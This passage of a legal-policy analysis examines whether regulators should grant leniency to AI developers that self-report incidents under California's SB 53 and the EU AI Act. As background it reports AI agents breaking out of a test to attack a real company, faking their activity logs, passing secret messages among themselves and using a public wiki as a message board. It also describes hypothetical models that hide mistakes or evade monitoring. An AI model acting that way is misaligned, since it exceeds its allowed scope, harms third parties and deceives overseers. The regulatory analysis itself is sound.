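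Snow was right about three of the four events in the definition, since nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited. Deception is harder to rule out. Arnold and Llerena thought in July that the agents might have deceived OpenAI, although public accounts did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The exclusion for tests arguably did not apply, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability and had not planned for an attack on a real company. The main obstacle was the requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk, because a break-in with no injuries is far less serious than mass casualties. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, also concluded that the breach probably fell below the threshold in California and under similar laws in New York and Illinois.

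The evidence of deception has become stronger since Snow spoke. About two weeks later, in late August, METR reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. Snow's office is not known to have reconsidered, and it might well reach the same answer, since the doubt about catastrophic risk remains. Still, another developer would be unwise to treat his remark as a ruling that developers need not report faked logs.

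OpenAI may be liable for a breach even if it was not required to report the hack. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into it. Under SB 53, he can seek a penalty from a large developer that broke its own framework, whether or not the resulting incident was reportable. A developer in this position could reveal its own breach by disclosing voluntarily, so it has an unusually good reason to want leniency.

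In the EU, whether a disclosure is compulsory or reveals a breach of the law depends largely on the AI Act's research exemption, Article 2(8). Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the exemption probably covers the incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions (MLex, 2026), so the answer may depend on whether a model's escape turns a contained test into a real-world one.

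OpenAI reported anyway, about a day after identifying its agents, well within the Code's five-day deadline. Anthropic went public six days after finding its first three breaches, and Commission officials have said only that it informed them before then, so its notice may or may not have met a five-day deadline.

A simpler case is a deception that appears only in a test designed to provoke it, such as a model hiding a mistake from its supervisors. SB 53 expressly excludes this from its definition of a critical safety incident. In Europe the behaviour would fit the Code's definition of deception, but it is not a serious incident because it has harmed nobody. It is probably not even a near miss, because a staged test could not have led to a serious incident. The authorities may still learn of it through the regular summaries in California or the risk assessments that the Code requires in Europe.

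The Californian exclusion is sensible because, without it, the developers that looked hardest for deception would have the most to report, and some would look less hard. Since the developer in this example has broken no rule, a promise of leniency would give it no reason to disclose the finding. That changes if the finding contradicts the developer's public claims. A developer that kept telling customers that its monitoring catches such deception, after its own test had shown otherwise, could be making a false statement under SB 53.

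### Whether compulsory reporting makes leniency unnecessary

A sceptic might say that authorities should simply enforce the duty to report instead of rewarding developers for obeying it. The argument runs as follows:

1. The law requires developers to report the incidents that authorities most need to know about.
2. Developers can tell which incidents those are.
3. The penalty for silence is heavy enough, given the chance of discovery, to make reporting the cheaper choice.
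4. Developers will therefore report these incidents without a promise of leniency.
5. Leniency lowers the expected penalty for poor safeguards, which makes developers less careful.

If all this is true, leniency gains the authorities nothing and costs them some deterrence.

The argument is a good one for developers that have done nothing else wrong. A punctual report costs such a developer no penalty, so even a modest fine for silence should be enough. But suppose that the report would reveal another breach. Let *S* be the additional penalty for failing to report, with *F* again the full penalty for the breach and *p* the chance of discovery. Reporting on time costs *F*, while silence costs *p*(*F* + *S*) on average. Reporting is cheaper only if

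$$S > \frac{(1-p)F}{p}$$

If *F* is 100 million and discovery is 30% likely, the penalty for silence has to exceed about 233 million for reporting to cost less than staying silent. If discovery is only 5% likely, it has to exceed 1.9 billion. SB 53 sets the same maximum penalty for failing to report an incident as for breaking a framework. If the two penalties are equal, reporting costs less only when the chance of discovery is above 50%. The authority would then probably discover the incident anyway, so it has little need for a reporting duty.

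The first premise is also weak, because the thresholds leave large gaps. Zaheed Kara's September policy brief for GovAI, a research organisation, examines the state and European rules. It notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, breached companies, government testers and the developers themselves, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. It also criticises the European rules for not requiring independent investigations or routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

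GovAI proposes extending compulsory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also proposes independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, clearer rules on what data developers must preserve, and more reliable ways to tell whose agent did what. Developers would have to plan how to fix their failures, and someone would check that they had made the fixes.

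Someone sceptical of leniency can accept these proposals, because a gap in a reporting duty is a reason to widen the duty. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts near misses as incidents alongside events that did harm, and notes that incident information helps to prevent repeats, reveal new risks and test whether safeguards work. But *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, prefers voluntary channels for near misses and warns that broad compulsory triggers could discourage voluntary sharing. AI companies have an interest in fewer duties, but the worry is reasonable. Once failing to report is an offence, lawyers will want to vet every odd log before an engineer mentions it to anyone outside the company. Wider duties also create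 more deadlines that developers could miss, and so more late reports for which an authority could grant leniency.

The second premise fails in practice because developers decide for themselves whether an incident must be reported. In September independent researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and looked for a way to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. A Commission spokesman said that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. That reading may be lawful, since the Act does not make the threshold clear, but it leaves the Commission relying on outsiders to find the incidents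 OpenAI does not report.

It can be hard to establish even whether a developer reported an incident, or when. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used a German wiki for software developers as a message board. Researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that OpenAI reported this to the Commission, while Euractiv says that it did not. The spokesman whom ABC Color quotes confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI but did not say which incident it covered, so it may have been the one about Hugging Face. He also declined to say when the report arrived, and without that date nobody can judge whether OpenAI delayed unduly.

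California has a similar problem. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reports. If the Office of Emergency Services receives no reports, that could mean that nothing reportable has happened or that developers have decided not to report incidents.

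The strongest case for leniency is for developers that report late. Once a developer has missed the deadline, it is already liable for the penalty for silence. Reporting now costs *F* + *S* for certain, while staying silent has an expected cost of *p*(*F* + *S*), which is lower unless discovery is certain. A heavier penalty for silence widens that gap and gives the developer more reason to stay silent. The developer may also have missed the deadline in good faith, because it thought an incident too minor to report and changed its mind a month later after finding something in its logs.

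Waiving the penalty for late reporting may not be enough to persuade a developer to report. Suppose the underlying breach carries a penalty of 100 million, the missed report adds 50 million, and the chance of discovery is 30%. Silence costs the developer 45 million on average, and a late report costs 150 million. If the authority waives the penalty for lateness, reporting still costs 100 million, so the authority would also have to cut the penalty for the underlying breach to less than 45 million.

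Leniency for late reports could encourage developers to wait and see whether anyone notices. An authority could reduce this risk by shrinking the discount the longer a developer waits and withdrawing it once its own investigation begins. To measure the delay, it would need to know when the developer first discovered the incident, which usually only the developer can show. OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May, but it limited the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded. An authority that accepted similar limits when granting leniency would largely be taking the developer's word for the date of discovery.

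GovAI also recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage candid, early reporting. A safe harbour that covered only the act of reporting would do little to reassure a developer whose report reveals poor safeguards. Extending it to the safeguards themselves would amount to immunity, which would seriously weaken deterrence if it applied to reckless developers. Encouraging early reporting should discourage delay, but it offers nothing to a developer that is already late.

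An earlier proposal, IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, would protect companies from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. For voluntary schemes, it also suggests that developers pay a deposit upfront and get it back in stages if they participate in good faith. A body such as CAISI has no fine to reduce, but if developers agreed to such a deposit, it would at least have money to return.

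## The penalties and the legal power to reduce them

No developer seems to have paid CAISI a returnable deposit, so the centre still has no penalty to reduce. The European Commission and California's attorney general can both make a developer pay, although the sums can differ by a factor of several hundred. Neither the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models nor SB 53 mentions reducing a penalty for self-reporting.

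### The Commission's fines

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to fine the developer of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to developers with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15% of it. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million.

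Article 101 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, gives four grounds for a fine:

- infringing the Act's rules on general-purpose models
- failing to answer a request for information or documents, or giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer
- failing to carry out a measure that the Commission has requested, such as a new safeguard
- failing to give the Commission access to a model that it wants to evaluate.

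Leniency for disclosure would mostly concern the first ground. The other three cover obstructing the Commission, which a developer that comes forward unprompted has usually not done. The second ground makes the timing of disclosure matter, because once the Commission has asked a developer how it monitors its models, leaving a known failure out of the answer can itself be an offence with the same maximum fine.

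The Commission can fine a developer only if it acted intentionally or negligently. If a model escaped from a well-built test environment through a flaw that no careful engineer would have spotted, the developer would owe no fine and would not need leniency. But its lawyers would have to be confident that the Commission would agree, and the developer's own report would be the main evidence. When Anthropic disclosed its first three breaches, it conceded that real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the problem. A regulator could read that as an admission of negligence or as ordinary hindsight.

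The 2 August start date matters for the best-known incident of the year, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for these fines, gives the Commission five years from the conduct to impose a fine. It does not settle whether the Commission can fine a developer for conduct before 2 August. A developer would have a strong argument that it cannot be fined for conduct that nobody had the power to fine at the time. The argument is weaker for a failure that continued into August, such as a missing safeguard, because the five years begin only when continuing conduct stops.

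Any step the Commission takes to investigate the conduct, including a request for information, restarts the five-year period. Even with restarts, the total cannot exceed ten years, plus any time the case spends before the Court of Justice. A developer that does not disclose therefore has to keep its secret for a long time.

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The developer could argue in that reply that its candour deserves a smaller fine, but by then it has already disclosed. The implementing regulation covers proceedings from opening to closing but contains no procedure for leniency or settlement, so a developer has no formal way to discuss a reduction before it discloses.

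A company that turns its own model into a product, such as a coding agent, may also face fines under *Article 75c*, which EU legislators added in 2026 and artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces. It applies to certain AI systems under the AI Office's direct supervision, mainly those that a company builds on its own model. If the Office finds that the company has not complied, it must adopt a non-compliance decision, whereas Article 101 lets the Commission choose not to fine. The Act treats references to the Office as references to the Commission, so the same body could offer leniency under both articles. A developer with a product on the market would want the offer to mention both.

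### Whether the Commission may reward self-reporting

When the Commission sets a fine under Article 101, it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and the fine must be proportionate and appropriate. It must also take into account any commitments the developer made in a code of practice or under Article 93(3), which lets the Commission make a developer's promised safeguards binding. Article 101 does not mention self-reporting or cooperation.

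The two articles before it mention both. Article 99(7) guides the national authorities that fine companies over AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to the text on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website, these authorities consider how far the company cooperated and whether the company itself notified them of the infringement. The same text shows almost the same two factors in Article 100, under which the European Data Protection Supervisor can fine EU institutions. It is a little odd that the law counts self-reporting in favour of an EU agency or a maker of recruitment software, but does not list it as a factor for a company whose model has broken into other people's servers.

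Legislators may have left the factor out deliberately. They included it in two articles but not the next, and courts often treat such differences as intentional. A plausible motive is that the Act already requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and legislators may not have wanted to reward them for obeying. But this doesn't fit the rest of the Act very well, because providers of high-risk AI systems have a similar reporting duty and Article 99(7) still gives them credit for notifying.

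Alternatively, the list in Article 101 may be short because it is general. The article does not forbid the Commission from considering other circumstances, and disclosure can affect those it must consider. A developer that reports and repairs an unmonitored test environment after a week has infringed for less time than one that leaves it running for a year. If the report lets a victim change its passwords before anyone misuses them, the infringement does less damage and is arguably less grave. Proportionality also gives the Commission a reason to distinguish a developer that confessed to a failure from one that hid the same failure.

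EU competition law supports this more generous reading. The regulation under which the Commission fines cartels names only gravity and duration as factors, yet since 1996 the Commission has cut or waived fines for cartel members that confess. The comparison is imperfect because the cartel regulation, unlike the AI Act, has no neighbouring article that names self-reporting. Still, a developer's lawyers would be right to expect that the Commission can reward cooperation under the AI Act too.

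The Commission can also decline to impose a fine at all, because Article 101 provides only that it "may" do so. Any fine it does impose must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". This could make complete immunity easier to justify than a 95% reduction, because the requirement to be dissuasive applies to even a token fine but not to a decision not to fine. The developer is unlikely to challenge either decision in court for being too lenient, since it would benefit from the leniency.

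The omission hurts a developer more if the Commission refuses to reduce its fine. A company fined by a national authority can cite Article 99(7) and argue that the authority ignored its notification. A developer fined under Article 101 would have to persuade the Court of Justice that proportionality required a discount that the article does not mention. The Court can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so a developer that sues for a discount could end up paying more.

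Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11* notes that the criteria for setting fines are less detailed for general-purpose models than for AI systems, which makes the fines harder to predict. This is a serious problem for leniency, because a developer deciding whether to disclose needs some idea of how much disclosure would reduce its fine. The Commission has not yet fined anyone under Article 101, so there are no earlier cases to compare.

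#### Commitments as a substitute

Codes of practice give some developers a firmer argument for leniency. The Commission must take account of commitments in a code, and signatories of the Code of Practice commit to reporting serious incidents. A signatory that reported on time could argue that the Commission has to weigh this in its favour. If it reported late, the Commission could count the broken commitment against it. The reporting commitment does not help a developer that discloses a failed safeguard before any serious incident has happened.

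Article 93(3) looks closer to immunity, because the Commission can accept a developer's commitments to reduce a systemic risk and declare that no further action is needed. The developer offers these commitments in a "structured dialogue" with the AI Office. A developer could therefore disclose that its model had learned to evade monitoring, promise better monitoring, and hope to avoid a fine.

Its lawyers should be cautious about that hope. Article 101 lists commitments under Article 93(3) among the factors the Commission considers when setting a fine. If such commitments always ruled out a fine, there would be little reason to list them. The declaration may therefore end the Commission's demands for safeguards but not its power to punish the developer's earlier conduct. The Commission could settle the doubt by stating in its decision that it will not fine the developer for the disclosed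 conduct.

The procedure also suits disclosures of continuing risks much better than disclosures of past breaches. A developer that admits to weak monitoring can offer to strengthen it, but one that admits to reporting an incident three months late has no continuing risk to reduce and so nothing to offer under Article 93(3), even though its offence may be less dangerous. Developers also cannot insist on a dialogue, because the AI Office decides whether to start one.

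### What a smaller fine leaves in place

The Commission can do more than fine a developer. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can request that a developer comply with certain duties, reduce a systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, restrict a model's sale, or withdraw or recall the model. A developer that fails to carry out a requested measure can be fined, as this is one of the four grounds for a fine. One of the Act's explanatory recitals, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also treats such measures as a means of enforcing the Act in their own right.

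The Commission can also order interim measures before it opens proceedings, such as keeping a model off the market. Article 5(3) of its implementing regulation allows this when the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence looks sufficient at first sight. A frank report from the developer could supply that evidence as soon as the Commission receives it.

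The Commission's power to order a recall does not depend on the size of the fine, so it could keep a promise to waive a developer's fine completely and still order a recall the same day.

The order could cost the company more than the fine. Suppose a company with €30 billion in annual turnover earns 15% of it in the EU, all from products that rely on one model. Its EU sales are €4.5 billion a year, or about €12.3 million a day. If the Commission kept the model off the market, the company would lose €900 million in sales, equal to the largest possible fine, in 73 days. Lower computing costs would offset part of that loss, but customers who switched to a rival might not return.

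This problem is less severe for the kind of incident that developers disclosed in 2026, because most of those incidents happened during testing, where the natural remedy is to repair the test environment. Anthropic cut off its test machines' internet access without waiting for an order. A recall is a bigger threat when the developer finds the dangerous behaviour in a model that customers already use. Even then, the Commission could reasonably promise to hear the developer's repair plan before ordering a withdrawal, except in an emergency. Article 93 already allows the AI Office to hold a structured dialogue with the developer before the Commission requests a measure.

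### California's civil penalty

The penalty clause in California's SB 53 applies only to large frontier developers. Such a developer is liable if it fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident as the law requires, or fails to follow its own safety framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, with no minimum and a maximum of $1 million per violation.

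Smaller frontier developers have the same duty under SB 53 to report critical safety incidents, but the law's penalty clause does not cover them. If a company with $400 million in revenue trained a very large model and did not report a critical safety incident, the attorney general would have no SB 53 penalty to waive. The same company could be fined up to €15 million in Europe.

California is stricter than the EU about fault. The Commission has to show intention or negligence, but SB 53 does not require either when a developer departs from its framework. The law's good-faith exemption covers only false statements, so a developer that skips a promised test because of an honest scheduling error still commits a violation, although a court would presumably consider it mild. Honest developers may need leniency more often in California than in Europe, even though the penalties are smaller.

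Only California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue for the penalty. SB 53 does not require him to sue, so he could decline to pursue a developer that came forward, or settle for less than he might have won. California's public enforcers often put settlements into a court judgment, and then a judge has to approve the terms.

If the case goes to trial, the judge must set the penalty according to the violation's severity. The attorney general can ask for a small penalty, and the judge would probably give that request some weight, but the attorney general no longer controls the amount. Disclosure may or may not make the violation less severe. If a developer quickly told a hospital about an intrusion by its model, the warning may have prevented harm and so reduced the severity. A developer that admits it misled the public a year ago deserves some credit for honesty, but the admission does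 not make the original statement less misleading. It is therefore much safer for an attorney general who wants to reward candour to do so before trial.

The attorney general also has discretion over how to count violations, because SB 53 does not define a single violation. Suppose a developer's framework promises that a person will review every high-risk test run, and the developer skips the review for 200 runs. The attorney general could treat this as one failure to follow the framework, with a penalty of up to $1 million, or argue for 200 failures, with a total penalty of up to $200 million. A court might well reject the higher count, but the developer's lawyers cannot rule it out when they advise on disclosure. An agreement to count the skipped reviews as one violation would therefore be valuable to the developer.

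SB 53's penalty clause does not let the attorney general take a model off the market, so a developer that discloses to California does not risk a recall under the act. The developer may still face other action, because the act leaves remedies under existing law intact.

#### The audit laws of September 2026

Two more Californian AI safety bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, became law on 9 September 2026. Both concern independent audits. An early version of SB 813 would have given developers a good deal of protection for submitting to an audit.

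That version, from March 2025, offered civil immunity for harm caused by an AI model if a private body designated by the attorney general had certified the model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The law firm Pillsbury described the protection as a defence in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage, unless the harm resulted from intentional misconduct. This was a safe harbour, since the developer earned protection by getting the model certified and did not have to disclose an offence. Because it applied to lawsuits over harm, it would not obviously have reduced a penalty under SB 53.

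The enacted law drops the immunity. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Developers do not have to use one. If somebody sues a developer over harm from its AI, an auditor's adherence to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could use a good audit to show that it took care, but it would still have to defend itself, and the text does not change SB 53's penalties.

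AB 1405 regulates auditors and does not appear to offer developers any relief from penalties. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 nobody may sell or conduct an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law without first registering with the state. The auditor must give the developer a report on the deficiencies it found and on whether the developer followed its internal safety standards, as far as the audit covered them. The auditor must keep the report and supporting documents for at least ten years.

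AB 1405 could make a developer's position slightly worse. A developer violates SB 53 if it fails to follow its own framework, and an audit report may describe that failure. The report goes to the developer, not the attorney general, but he might obtain it in an investigation. A developer whose auditor holds such a report has less reason to expect its breach to stay secret, which makes early disclosure more attractive. The same risk gives developers a reason not to commission an audit. A promise of leniency for breaches found by voluntary audits would address this, but neither law contains one.

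### How large a reduction has to be

A developer that trusts an offer of leniency completely may still find it too small. Let *r* be the share of the fine that the authority waives, so that *r* is 50% for a half-price fine and 100% for immunity. Let *C* be the other costs that disclosure brings, such as legal fees and lost customers. As before, *F* is the full fine and *p* is the chance that the authority would have discovered the offence anyway. Disclosure is the cheaper course if

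$$(1-r)F + C < pF$$

The company with €30 billion in turnover could be fined up to €900 million. If the chance of discovery is 20%, silence costs it €180 million on average. If the Commission halves the fine, disclosure costs €450 million plus *C*, so the company stays silent. Even if disclosure had no other costs, the Commission would have to waive more than 80% of the fine to make disclosure the cheaper option. With full immunity, the company gains by disclosing only if *C* is below €180 million.

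The 20% chance of discovery is an assumption, and no one has good data on the real figure. It covers the whole period in which the Commission could impose a fine. If outsiders have a 4.4% chance of discovering an incident in any given year, the chance is about 20% over five years and 36% over ten. It also depends on how many employees know. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general. These are often the people who read the logs, so the chance of discovery may be well above 20% when a whole safety team knows that the company broke its framework.

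The table gives the results for other chances of discovery.

| Chance of discovery | Reduction needed if disclosure has no other costs | Other costs must be below, with immunity from a €900 million fine | Other costs must be below, with immunity from a $1 million penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | More than 95% | €45 million | $50,000 |
| 20% | More than 80% | €180 million | $200,000 |
| 50% | More than 50% | €450 million | $500,000 |
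| 80% | More than 20% | €720 million | $800,000 |

Modest discounts encourage disclosure only when discovery is already likely. A 30% reduction in the penalty, for instance, makes disclosure worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is above 70%, and an authority likely to discover the behaviour anyway gains less from being told.

The Californian penalties are tiny compared with the revenue of any company that SB 53 can penalise. At a 20% chance of discovery, immunity from the maximum penalty for one violation is worth $200,000 to the developer, and a serious investigation by an outside law firm could easily cost more. Leniency from the attorney general would therefore rarely determine whether a developer discloses a single violation. Fear of the penalty would rarely determine it either, so a large developer that hides one violation is probably worried about lawsuits, customers or other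 regulators. The offer becomes more valuable if the attorney general could plausibly allege many violations. With 200 violations and the same chance of discovery, the maximum penalty is $200 million, silence costs $40 million on average, and immunity could well persuade the developer to disclose.

These calculations assume the maximum fine, which the Commission may seldom impose. If the developer's lawyers expect a fine of €90 million instead of €900 million, silence costs only €18 million on average, so immunity can offset at most €18 million of the other costs of confessing. An authority with a reputation for small fines has less to offer a developer that confesses. The Commission's restraint so far may have been wise for other reasons, but it does not help a future leniency scheme.

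A recall complicates the calculation because it could follow either disclosure or discovery. If the Commission is bound to order a recall after disclosure, disclosing raises the chance of one from 20% to 100%, which adds 80% of the recall's cost to the developer's expected costs. If there are no other costs, immunity from the €900 million fine makes disclosure worthwhile only when the recall would cost less than €225 million, or about 18 days of EU sales for the company in the earlier example. A developer that expected to lose the EU market for three weeks would do better to stay silent, even with a trustworthy promise of immunity from the largest possible fine.

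Growth in the developer's turnover has the opposite effect. Article 101 ties the maximum fine to turnover in the "preceding financial year", which probably means the year before the Commission's decision, as it does in competition cases. Suppose turnover doubled to €60 billion before the Commission discovered the offence. The maximum fine would then be €1.8 billion, and silence would cost €360 million on average. If the Commission dealt with a disclosure now, while the maximum was still €900 million, a reduction of just over 60% would be enough, again leaving other costs aside.

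## How a promise of leniency binds the authority that makes it

A developer has to disclose before it receives any leniency, so it needs a remedy if the authority changes its mind. Whether it has one depends mostly on the form of the promise. An authority can make a speech, publish a policy, sign an agreement, ask a court to approve a settlement, or persuade the legislature to pass a statute. The table lists these from weakest to strongest.

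| Form of promise | What the developer could do if the authority broke it | What a successor in office could do |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Complain in public | Ignore it |
| Published policy | In the EU, ask a court to cut or annul the fine. In the United States, usually only ask the judge for a smaller penalty | Replace it for later disclosures |
| Signed agreement | Use it as a defence once the authority sues or prosecutes | Escape it by proving that the developer broke it first |
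| Court-approved settlement | Ask the court to enforce its own judgment | Ask the court to change it, with a good reason |
| Statute | Ask a court to dismiss the case, because the authority has no power to bring it | Ask the legislature to repeal it |

Speeches do little to bind an authority, because courts seldom let an official's words override the law. If Jay Clayton said on television that developers who report promptly have nothing to fear, a developer could not use the broadcast to block a later lawsuit by a federal agency, let alone one by California. EU courts are slightly more generous and protect a company that relied on precise and unconditional assurances from someone with authority to give them, but few speeches are that precise. The AI Office's staff cannot decide fines, so it would be risky for a developer to admit a violation on the strength of a reassuring email from the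 unit that reads incident reports.

A statute gives the most protection, because the authority cannot change it alone and courts are reluctant to let a repeal hurt people who have already relied on the old law. It is also the hardest promise to obtain. An earlier version of California's SB 813 offered developers immunity in lawsuits, but legislators removed the immunity before the bill passed.

### The Commission's cartel notice

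The European Commission wrote the rules of its cartel leniency programme itself. Its current rules, in the 2006 Leniency Notice, replaced wide discretion over fines with something close to a fixed schedule of reductions. As the European Commission's *Leniency* explains, the first company to report a secret cartel pays no fine if its information is good enough to start an investigation. Companies that apply once the investigation has begun can earn a reduction if their evidence significantly strengthens the case. The first gets 30% to 50% off, the next 20% to 30%, and the rest up to 20%.

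Applicants must cooperate fully, leave the cartel, preserve evidence, and keep their application secret. The Commission decides the exact fine reduction within each band, and it has tended to be generous. By September 2022, 74% of the companies in the top band had received at least 40% off their fines, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) on Leniency* (2022).

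The Commission calculates these reductions after applying the legal cap on the fine, which would matter a great deal for a large AI developer. If a developer would face a €2 billion fine without the cap, and the cap is €900 million, a 50% reduction applied after the cap leaves a fine of €450 million. Applied before the cap, the same reduction would give €1 billion, which the cap would lower to €900 million, so the developer would gain nothing from the reduction.

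A cartel member can also estimate the fine to which the discount will apply. The Commission's guidelines start from a percentage of the company's sales of the affected product, and *Setting Fines in Antitrust Cases*, a review of how the Commission applied them, found that it generally chose between 15% and 17% for cartels. As far as is known, the Commission has not published similar guidelines for AI fines, so a developer promised a 50% discount today could not estimate the fine being reduced.

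EU courts hold the Commission to its notices partly through the principle of *legitimate expectations*, under which a public body may not go back on clear assurances that someone reasonably relied on. The European Commission's first leniency notice, the *Commission Notice on the non-imposition or reduction of fines in cartel cases* (1996), accepted that it would create such expectations. By contrast, the *Model Leniency FAQ* (2017), from Ireland's competition authority, the CCPC, warns that the model programme European competition authorities drew up as a template for national ones "does not give rise to any legitimate expectations". An AI developer's lawyers would check for such a disclaimer before considering the percentage reductions in fines.

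Equal treatment also restrains the Commission. In *Dansk Rørindustri and Others v Commission* (2005), a case about a cartel in district heating pipes, the European Court of Justice held that the Commission limits its own discretion when it publishes rules on fines. It may depart from them only if it gives reasons compatible with equal treatment. A company that met every condition for leniency and still received the full fine could therefore ask the EU courts to reduce it, and the Commission would have to justify treating that company worse than others.

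The pipe companies also argued that they had expected fines at the level the Commission used to impose, but the Court held that the Commission was free to raise the general level. A notice can therefore make the percentage reduction fairly safe, but it doesn't fix the size of the fine. A notice also doesn't bind the Court, so a developer that sued because it received a reduction of 40% instead of 50% would risk a higher fine.

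Cartel members have had little reason to sue over broken promises. By October 2022, the Commission had withdrawn conditional immunity only once, from Deltafina, a tobacco company that had told other cartel members about its application before the Commission's inspections. Chambers' *Cartels 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, concludes that the notice and past cases give applicants "a high degree of legal certainty". When the Commission replaced its 2002 notice in 2006, it applied the new terms only to cartels that nobody had yet reported under the old ones, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Revised EU Leniency Notice* (2006).

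### Whether the Commission could issue a notice for AI

The Commission could probably issue a leniency notice under Article 101 of the AI Act without new legislation, since the fining power behind its cartel leniency programme does not mention leniency either. A critic could object that legislators deliberately left self-reporting out of Article 101, but would struggle to bring that objection to court. The developer that received leniency would not complain, and outsiders can rarely challenge the Commission's decision not to impose a fine.

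The Commission itself should issue the notice, as it did the cartel notice, to create real expectations. An AI Office FAQ page would be easier to publish but much weaker. Even the Commission's leniency FAQs carry a warning that they are not a statement of the law.

The Commission could also add a leniency procedure to Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which governs its AI fining proceedings and currently has none. This would bind the Commission more firmly than a notice, but its power to write the regulation covers procedure and might not extend to fixed discounts. Amending the regulation would also take longer than issuing a notice. The Commission opened a draft of the current regulation for comment on 12 March 2026 and adopted the final text on 20 July. The final text made at least one change in developers' favour. It gives them 21 days to answer preliminary findings, up from a minimum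 of 14 in the draft described in CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

Until the Commission does one of these things, a developer that discloses cannot easily get a final answer. Under Article 6 of the regulation, the Commission closes proceedings if it finds "no grounds" for a fining decision. That provision suits a developer that turned out to be innocent better than one that confessed, because a confession fairly clearly provides grounds for a fine. The Commission could instead decline to open proceedings, but then the developer would have no closing decision to rely on.

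Even after closing a case, the Commission can reopen it if the developer breaks its commitments, if safeguards prove ineffective, if the systemic risk changes significantly, or if the decision rested on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The regulation lists these grounds after the word "including", so there may be others. The last ground is reasonable for a developer that lied, but "incomplete" could also describe the information from an honest developer that reported before it had finished reading its logs. Anthropic first counted three breaches and found a fourth in August. If the Commission had closed a case based on the first count, it could have reopened it over the fourth breach, even though Anthropic found that breach itself.

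A developer can be certain of avoiding a fine only when the five-year time limit for imposing fines runs out, and any investigative step restarts that limit. The European Commission counts an invitation to a structured dialogue as such a step, even though a developer may enter the dialogue hoping to avoid a fine. If a breach ended on 1 October 2026 and the Commission issued an invitation on 1 September 2031, it could impose a fine until 1 September 2036. The present Commission's term ends in 2029, so two later Commissions could decide whether to fine the developer. A notice would reduce this risk considerably if it stated that leniency, once granted, covers all the conduct disclosed and still applies under later Commissions.

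A notice should also deal with volunteered documents. Under Article 9 of the regulation, anyone who volunteers documents agrees that the Commission may let a company facing preliminary findings see them. The regulation restricts who may see them and for what purpose. This access hardly matters if the case is only against the developer that disclosed, but it matters more if the documents lead the Commission to investigate a business partner.

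### Stolt-Nielsen and the value of a signature

American prosecutors usually state that their published policies give nobody rights that can be enforced in court. A signed agreement can give a company such rights, as the US Justice Department learned in its dispute with Stolt-Nielsen, a Luxembourg shipping company.

From 1998, Stolt-Nielsen and two competitors, Odfjell and Jo Tankers, illegally divided up customers for liquid cargo shipping. In early 2002 Stolt-Nielsen's general counsel, Paul O'Brien, found a memo about the arrangement, raised concerns with the chairman and resigned. He then sued the company. The Wall Street Journal reported the lawsuit that November, and Stolt-Nielsen's outside lawyer asked the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division about leniency.

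The Justice Department's Antitrust Division had a published leniency policy. The Third Circuit's *Stolt-Nielsen, S.A. v. United States of America* (2006) lists the policy's seven conditions for companies that came forward after an investigation had begun. Some were factual, such as being the first to report. Another required the government to decide that leniency would not be unfair to others, which gave it considerable discretion to refuse.

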